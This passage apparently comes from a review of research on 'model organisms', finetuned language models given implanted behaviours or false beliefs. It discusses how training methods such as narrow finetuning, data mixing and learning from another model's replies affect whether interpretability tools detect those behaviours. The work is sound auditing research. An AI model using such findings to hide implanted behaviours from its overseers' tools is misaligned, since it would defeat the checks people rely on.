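The model organisms may be unrealistically easy to interpret. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* attributes the traces to overfitting on data that is all about one subject. With an equal amount of unrelated text mixed in, no investigator averaged a grade above 2. Ordinary chat-tuning left little or no trace. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train 61 organisms, including several with false beliefs about baking. They matched how strongly the organisms showed each behaviour, yet the success of their interpretability tools varied widely with the training method. Organisms that learned the behaviour from another model's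 replies were usually much harder to interpret.

An unusual training recipe can also make a behaviour harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of these organisms and found that the logit lens, a common tool, worked better on those that had kept more of their general abilities. Kassem and colleagues did not vary the training method, so their ten successes don't show whether Delta-Crosscoder would find the same behaviour in a model that learned it alongside many other behaviours.
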